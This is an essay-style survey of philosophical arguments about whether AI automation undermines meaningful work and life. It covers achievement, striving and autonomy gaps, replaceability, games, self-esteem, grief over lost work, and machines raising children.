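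Scripter considers an objection to achievement spread. Suppose a company sold a device that let anybody cure any disease with a touch. Many more people would heal the sick, but it would be too easy to count as an achievement. Scripter replies that doctors' work is still hard enough to count while software takes over only a subordinate task, such as diagnosis, and leaves them other difficult ones, such as surgery. It also helps that doctors are not competing, since a cure in West Virginia does not make a cure in Boston less of an achievement.

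This reply depends on how many difficult tasks remain, and Scripter offers it only for the near and middle term. Nyholm and Rüther similarly argue that AI could add meaning by freeing people's time only if it does not take over the meaningful activities as well. Danaher and Nyholm can also question how much the rural doctor gains. Her patient's survival is a more valuable output than she could have produced before, but her causal contribution is smaller because the software did some of the work that used to be hers. Their theory has no formula for weighing the more valuable output against the smaller contribution.

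Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse workers. Choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and picking goods at high speed for a whole shift is still hard. The workers instead lose control over their own movements, and managers monitor their pace through the same scanners that direct them. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. The label affects the remedy, because a manager who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might introduce competitions and awards and leave the surveillance in place.

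Danaher and Nyholm could try to treat constant control as a loss of voluntariness, the one condition they expected automation to leave largely intact. They would have to extend that condition to cover how much choice people have while doing their jobs, as well as whether they choose them. But Scripter has the stronger case, because constant control is bad for a worker even in a job that never offered her any achievements. A theory of achievement therefore cannot fully explain what is wrong with it.

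### Games in place of work

Danaher's earlier book, *Automation and Utopia* (2019), considers a future in which automation has spread throughout society. Drawing on Metz, Danaher argues that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual sources of meaning and leave them mainly with art and games. People might keep up with the machines by merging with them as cyborgs. Danaher prefers a "utopia of games", partly because cyborgs might never escape work.

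The games can be chess or sport as well as computer simulations, as long as little of importance depends on them and the players know it. Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she would not be playing golf. Games can call for ingenuity, courage and fairness even though nobody needs the result, so a person can spend a life on them without being useful.

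Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther (2023) accept the diagnosis and think the problem is worse. On some theories, including one reading of Metz's, what a person aims at can give her life meaning even if she achieves nothing. Knell and Rüther reply that it is irrational to aim at something without a realistic chance of success, so if machines do all the work, people will lose the opportunity to strive for valuable results as well as to produce them. They call this a striving gap.

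In Knell and Rüther's view, games close neither gap. A trivial game produces nothing of objective value, and players who know that it is trivial cannot sensibly aim at anything of objective value. Knell and Rüther grant that games may be good for people's well-being but regard meaning as a separate good. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's stone stay at the top of the hill after it has rolled down a million times. His task now fits Danaher's definition of a game, because it has an artificial obstacle and a goal he can reach, but Knell and Rüther doubt that this makes it meaningful.

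Danaher can object that this is just a very bad game. It involves little skill and no company, whereas Wolf thought basketball had become valuable as an occasion for skill and friendship. To use this defence, Danaher would have to say that only the results of games are trivial and playing them can be worth a great deal. Bradford's theory would support that, since she thinks a difficult process can be valuable even when its product is worthless.

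Knell and Rüther would rather have everyone work part-time in care or teaching, where they think machines cannot adequately replace people because machines lack empathy. In their free time, people could study science and art that others have produced. Wolf thinks passive admiration is not enough for meaning, but Knell and Rüther answer that understanding a theory or a symphony takes real effort. The carers would be useful, but most would not be indispensable, because a patient who wants a human carer could usually accept a different one. Someone who studies physics for its own sake would not have to be useful at all. Knell and Rüther admit that people with little gift for caring and little interest in art or science would find less meaning than others.

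### The spanning-tree algorithm

These positions lead to different conclusions about a result from November 2026. If every possible cable between a group of towns has a price, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds such a tree without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. According to Aaronson, earlier methods had come extremely close, but the last step had been a huge open problem for decades. The three credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify the work, then simplify and clarify it.

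Danaher and Nyholm would call the discovery an achievement gap, because the result is valuable but none of the three contributed the main ideas. They could still count the checking and rewriting as a smaller achievement, and perhaps a demanding one. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, describes how the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand another AI proof, which addressed a conjecture she had worked on since about 2009.

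The human share can be much larger. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), on a different network problem, builds on a result its author had already proved for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra then extended that result to networks in general. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, the author can claim part of the discovery, somewhat like engineers who design a car and leave robots to build it, except that here the machine also did some of the designing.

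Tigard would see no gap in the spanning-tree case. Anyone who reads the authors' statement will stop thinking they deserve praise for the main ideas, though they may deserve some for their care and candour. Parmer would say their work is meaningful as part of the practice of computer science, which does not end with one algorithm, provided they still help decide what the field should try next. In Danaher's utopia, people might look for such algorithms without a machine's help, as a game.

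Scripter could call it an achievement swap, since the authors gave up discovery for verification and explanation. But Scripter's doctors handed over a subordinate task and kept the main one, while these authors seem to have done the reverse. Whether they did depends on the aim of the field. If the aim is to produce new algorithms, the machine did the most important part. If it is for people to understand why algorithms work, the authors kept the main task, because discovery serves understanding as diagnosis serves healing. Knell and Rüther would also value the part the authors kept, since they think understanding what others have discovered can give a life meaning.

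The authors were useful to anyone who wanted a correct and readable proof, but other experts could probably have done the same job, and machines may soon do more of it. Aaronson notes that AI proofs now routinely come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A computer can then verify the proof, but a person who wants to understand it still has to work through it herself.

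## Being replaceable, and a world without needed work: 2021 to 2026

Most people are replaceable at work, as the researchers behind the spanning-tree paper were. When a city hires a bus driver, it usually turns away others who could drive the route just as well, so her passengers would have reached their offices without her. In *Contribution, Replaceability and the Meaning of Our Lives*, Smilansky (2021) argues that this threatens the ordinary idea of what it is to contribute.

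Smilansky distinguishes two concepts of contribution, which reduces the sense of paradox but does not remove it. The paradox remains because the driver, like Wolf's dermatologist, can be proud of useful work but has hardly left the world better than it would have been without her. Smilansky thinks that doing good that would not otherwise have been done may be very important for a meaningful life. Because this conclusion is uncomfortable, he also considers the dangers of disclosing it openly.

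As long as workers are scarce, the driver adds to the total work that gets done, even if someone else could have taken her job. If she takes it, the runner-up does something else, perhaps delivering parcels, and both the passengers and the parcels arrive. But if machines could do both jobs cheaply, the city could put one on every bus and a delivery company could put one in every van, so her decision to work would add almost nothing.

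### Wanting to be the one who succeeds

Joshua Lewis Thomas, in *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* (2019), imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, competing for a grant that can fund only one of them. Whoever gets it would cure cancer, and the other would end up with no significant achievement. Beth only wants to relieve suffering, so she does not mind who gets the grant. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he would want the grant for himself even if Beth's cure would work better and cost less.

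Thomas concludes that wanting a meaningful life is self-interested, because it means wanting to be the person who succeeds. Thomas attributes this wish to the fear of disappearing without a trace. People who raise children, make art or cure diseases leave something of themselves behind when they die.

Andy does not need to be indispensable, though, and neither does the winner of a close scientific race. He knows that Beth would find a cure without him. Hers might be better, in which case patients would be better off if he had never applied. He only wants to be the one who finds a cure, and he would lose that chance if a machine won the grant, just as he would if Beth did.

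Real scientists rarely have such pure motives, and most presumably want to help cure cancer as well as see it cured. Wolf could add that a scientist who would give patients a worse cure so that he could be the one to discover it hardly loves the project in the way her theory requires.

### Meaning as benefit to others

In *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Stevenson holds that a life's meaning depends only on how it affects the well-being of others. A life gains meaning insofar as it promotes or protects their well-being and loses meaning insofar as it reduces it, and the balance determines how meaningful the life is. This theory requires more usefulness for a meaningful life than any other considered so far.

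How much the theory demands depends on what counts as benefiting someone. If the bus driver must make people better off than they would have been without her, she gains little meaning from her job, and in a fully automated world hardly anyone's work would give any. If she only has to be the one who drives them, her work keeps its meaning as long as they ride with her. Stevenson's short statement of the theory, that others are "made better off from that life having been", suggests the stricter reading but does not rule out the other.

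One objection to asymmetric welfarism is that a life can hardly be meaningful if the person living it feels alienated from it. Stevenson describes a woman who finds homes for orphaned children but does not consider the work meaningful, and who might quit for that reason alone. Under asymmetric welfarism, her work is still very meaningful. Stevenson replies that the objection confuses finding one's life meaningful with its being meaningful, and that the woman lacks fulfilment, a separate way a life can go well.

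That reply preserves the theory but makes it less relevant to automation. If fulfilment is separate from meaning, people whose work nobody needs could lead fulfilled but nearly meaningless lives. They might not lack what most people have in mind when they worry about losing meaning.

### Existential unemployment

On Stevenson's theory, research or art that benefits nobody gives its author's life no meaning. O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, assumes instead that research and art are valuable in themselves, and argues that machines threaten them too, because it might become pointless for people to do this work if machines do it more efficiently.

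O'Brien expects this to happen in two ways. First, people would have less incentive to do such work, and humanity might lose many of its skills. Second, even if some people carried on, the mere existence of the machines would undermine the meaning and value of what they did. O'Brien considers this problem harder to solve than the automation of work that matters only for its results. A dishwasher gives people more time for painting and physics, but if machines take over painting and physics, there may be nothing comparable to spend the time on.

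The claim about mere existence goes further than Danaher and Nyholm's argument, which concerns machines that actually do the work. It is also in tension with O'Brien's starting point, because if an activity is valuable in itself, a faster way to get the product should not remove that value, as Bradford's examples of climbers and home bakers suggest.

The claim is more plausible for research than for painting, because a researcher is usually trying to find something out, while a painter has no answer to look up. If a machine could tell the researcher the answer in a minute, spending ten years on the question would be like searching the house for keys that her husband is holding, however skillfully she searched.

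O'Brien rejects the proposal by Suits and Danaher that people should accept total automation and devote themselves to games. O'Brien argues instead that the threat gives us a prima facie reason to slow AI development, one that other considerations could outweigh. For a patient waiting for Andy's or Beth's cure, the need for treatment would probably outweigh it.

### Jobs protected from machines

In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) ask whether holding AI back would preserve what people get from working. They focus on self-esteem, which they define as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages, and identify four ways work supports it. A janitor may be proud of providing for his family, and a novelist of the status her profession gives her. Sherlock Holmes takes pride in using rare abilities, and a doctor may be proud of serving a larger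 good, such as her patients' health.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that if a government let companies develop AI but banned them from using it where it would threaten people's professional identity, workers would know that the policy was keeping them in their jobs. The janitor would know that a machine could clean better and that, if the state paid a basic income, his family would no longer depend on his wages. A radiologist who looks for early signs of breast cancer would know that a machine could do it more accurately for a fraction of the cost. If she cared enough about reducing suffering, she might feel obliged to lobby for the machine that would replace her. Holmes would lose less because, although he would no longer be uniquely suited to solving mysteries, he could still enjoy solving them and take pride in getting better at it.

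Cordasco and Véliz consider two objections. The first is that the janitor still does the work and brings home the money. They answer that he would feel he had the job as a favour, which could be humiliating. The second is that people are good at flattering themselves, so the radiologist might convince herself that patients would refuse a machine's diagnosis. They reply that self-esteem is valuable in itself only when it rests on beliefs that track the truth, and they compare false pride to the pleasures of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any experience its user wants. If they are right, keeping quiet about how replaceable people are would not protect self-esteem worth having, even though Smilansky's worry about disclosure might seem to recommend it.

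The argument is strongest for the radiologist. Other radiologists could always have replaced her, and she was proud of her work anyway, but now her patients get worse diagnoses because the hospital keeps her on. The janitor's case depends less on the machine than on the basic income, since without a basic income his wages would still feed his family. Many farmers and orchestral musicians also depend on public subsidies without being ashamed of their work. Surveys could test whether protected workers lose their self-esteem, but Cordasco and Véliz rely largely on intuition.

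Cordasco and Véliz also consider halting AI development, which would let people go on doubting whether machines would ever have outperformed them. They reject this because the United States and China would be unlikely to agree and because it would give up too many benefits. In mathematics and computer science, the AI proofs of November 2026 have since removed much of the doubt that a halt was supposed to preserve. Cordasco and Véliz would rather people design machines that work with humans, and look for self-esteem in play and in being excellent friends, relatives and citizens.

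### Lederman on grief

In his essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, first published in 2025, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers what would be lost if everything went well. He imagines a post-instrumental world, in which machines meet all important needs and no human work is needed. He has felt recurrent dread about such a future since ChatGPT's release, and he asks whether the dread is justified.

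Lederman starts with discovery, which he grew up thinking of as one of the great prizes in life. He concludes that it is not valuable in itself. If it were, machines that made all the discoveries would cause an irreparable loss, because discoveries are scarce. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen, because nobody could be first there again. But if we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Lederman argues, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he was the one who relieved human suffering. In Lederman's view, a discovery matters for what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding gained or the problem solved.

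In Lederman's example, however, the alien left all the patients for Fleming to help, whereas a machine that discovered a drug and supplied it to hospitals would leave him nobody to treat. The example shows that being first is worth little by itself, but a discoverer beaten by a machine could also lose the chance to help patients, which would be a much greater loss.

Lederman thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is good in itself and improves the life of the person who does it. A post-instrumental world would have no diseases left to cure, so everyone should agree that something of value would disappear. Those he calls hardline pessimists also think that the world would be worse on balance and that nothing could make up for the loss. Lederman finds an extreme version of this view in Karl Marx's notebooks of 1844, where people fully realise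 their nature only by producing what others need.

Lederman gives several reasons for rejecting hardline pessimism:

- Most work is bad. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, could not find a job that left him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and back and took up what he called "lying flat". His post about it in 2021 started a movement among overworked young Chinese.
- Philosophers who mourn work may be mistaking the values of their own upbringing for the fundamental values of human life.
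- It is narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.
- Other goods could more than compensate. People would still have love and friendship, and they could enjoy better art than any human has made. They could travel to Mars, take on projects that meet no need, come to understand what machines had discovered, and shape their own characters.

A reader of the essay objected that only academics could live a life of hobbies and that most people need real objectives. Lederman answered that academics are often worse at living that way, because they love their jobs and get much of their sense of worth from them.

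None of this makes the dread go away, and Lederman thinks it is partly grief. His wife's parents live in an Alpine valley in Italy where the local dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people miss that world, but they do not want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks people could reasonably grieve for needed work in the same way, even if they were better off without it. He was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it, and he sympathises with Lee Sedol. He now feels part of human science even though he cannot follow all its details, but he fears he would understand the machines' projects too poorly to feel part of them.

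The appeal to upbringing applies equally to Lederman's own belief in the value of service. His parents taught him to value answering real needs, but he does not conclude that service only seems good to him because they raised him that way. The charge of narcissism also proves less than he needs. Beth would be delighted if a machine cured cancer, and she could still think that oncologists' lives had become less meaningful.

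Lederman also weighs all the goods in a life together, including beauty and freedom from illness, and meaning is only one of them. Someone could accept that a post-instrumental world would be better overall and still believe that people in it would lead less meaningful lives. Love and friendship could make up for the meaning people would lose by no longer being of service, but a view of the mountains on Mars probably could not.

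### Losses that are hard to make up

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers an earlier period, in which machines have taken many people's jobs but society still revolves around work. Optimists tell the unemployed that they can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in better activities than the ones they lost. Scripter accepts that meaning does not have to come from work and that work's importance depends on people's psychology and their society. But this dependence is also why people cannot simply switch to something else.

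Some of the obstacles are social. A job lets people contribute on a larger scale than they could alone, and in a culture that ranks people by their careers, losing it can make them feel like failures. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied what they call deaths of despair in the United States. They argue that when jobs disappeared, working-class customs, marriages and communities broke down too, and that this caused more despair than the loss of money.

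People's own histories can also be obstacles. Scripter draws on theories in which meaning comes from commitments, projects and identities that people build over years. Suppose self-driving lorries replaced truckers almost overnight. A trucker who saw life on the road as part of his identity would suffer what Scripter calls a meaning whack, the sudden loss of a source of meaning. He would also suffer a meaning wipe, the loss of a whole kind of source, because no other company would need a driver either. A basic income could replace his wages but not that identity, and he might have neither the training nor the inclination to find meaning in music or sport instead. Even a new role in which he helped more people might not restore what he had lost, and Scripter thinks theories concerned only with consequences overlook this.

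Scripter says that some losses cannot be made up, but also allows that people can form new identities. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can count on recovering and some people never will. This still matters for Lederman's claim about compensation, because if truckers lose their way of life, they are not compensated by their grandchildren getting to visit Mars. Lederman comes close to saying this when he doubts that he could adapt to a world his grandchildren would enjoy. Scripter quotes Lederman approvingly on grief, and accepts that future generations who have never known work may have nothing to mourn.

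Scripter's account seems to imply that being needed matters most to people who have built their lives around it. A trucker who loved the road more than the deliveries might be happy to drive an empty truck across Texas, but Lederman, who grew up believing that people should answer real needs, probably would not be.

Like O'Brien, Scripter is sympathetic to slowing AI down. Cordasco and Véliz's objection to protected jobs applies less to a temporary delay, because workers would not have to pretend their jobs were still necessary. They would have time to build other lives before the jobs disappeared.

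### Raising children

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem to the family. As Lederman reports the argument, Bostrom thinks that parents who love their children might come to let machines raise them. A machine could be better than parents at teaching a child to read, and it would never lose patience with her. On this argument, parents who sometimes snap at their child would be selfish to keep the machine from raising her.

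Lederman finds it hard to say whether Bostrom is right. He points out that at least some care meets small needs, unlike curing a fatal disease, so the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a machine do it better. Even if parents no longer changed nappies, they and their children could still love each other. Cordasco and Véliz think AI is unlikely to make people stop raising their children, since most people want to be there for those they love.

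Lederman's first answer fits what people believe about parents. Some couples are much more patient than their neighbours, but nobody thinks the neighbours are selfish for keeping their newborn. Bostrom could reply that a machine's advantage would be far larger. Lederman's point about small needs would not apply if the machine spared children serious harm, but it would if the machine only spared them an occasional sharp word at bedtime.

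His second answer is less secure. The girl who wakes from a nightmare calls for her father partly because he is the one who came on other nights. If a machine had always come instead, she might call for the machine. Her father could love her just as much, but she would have less reason to want him rather than anyone else.
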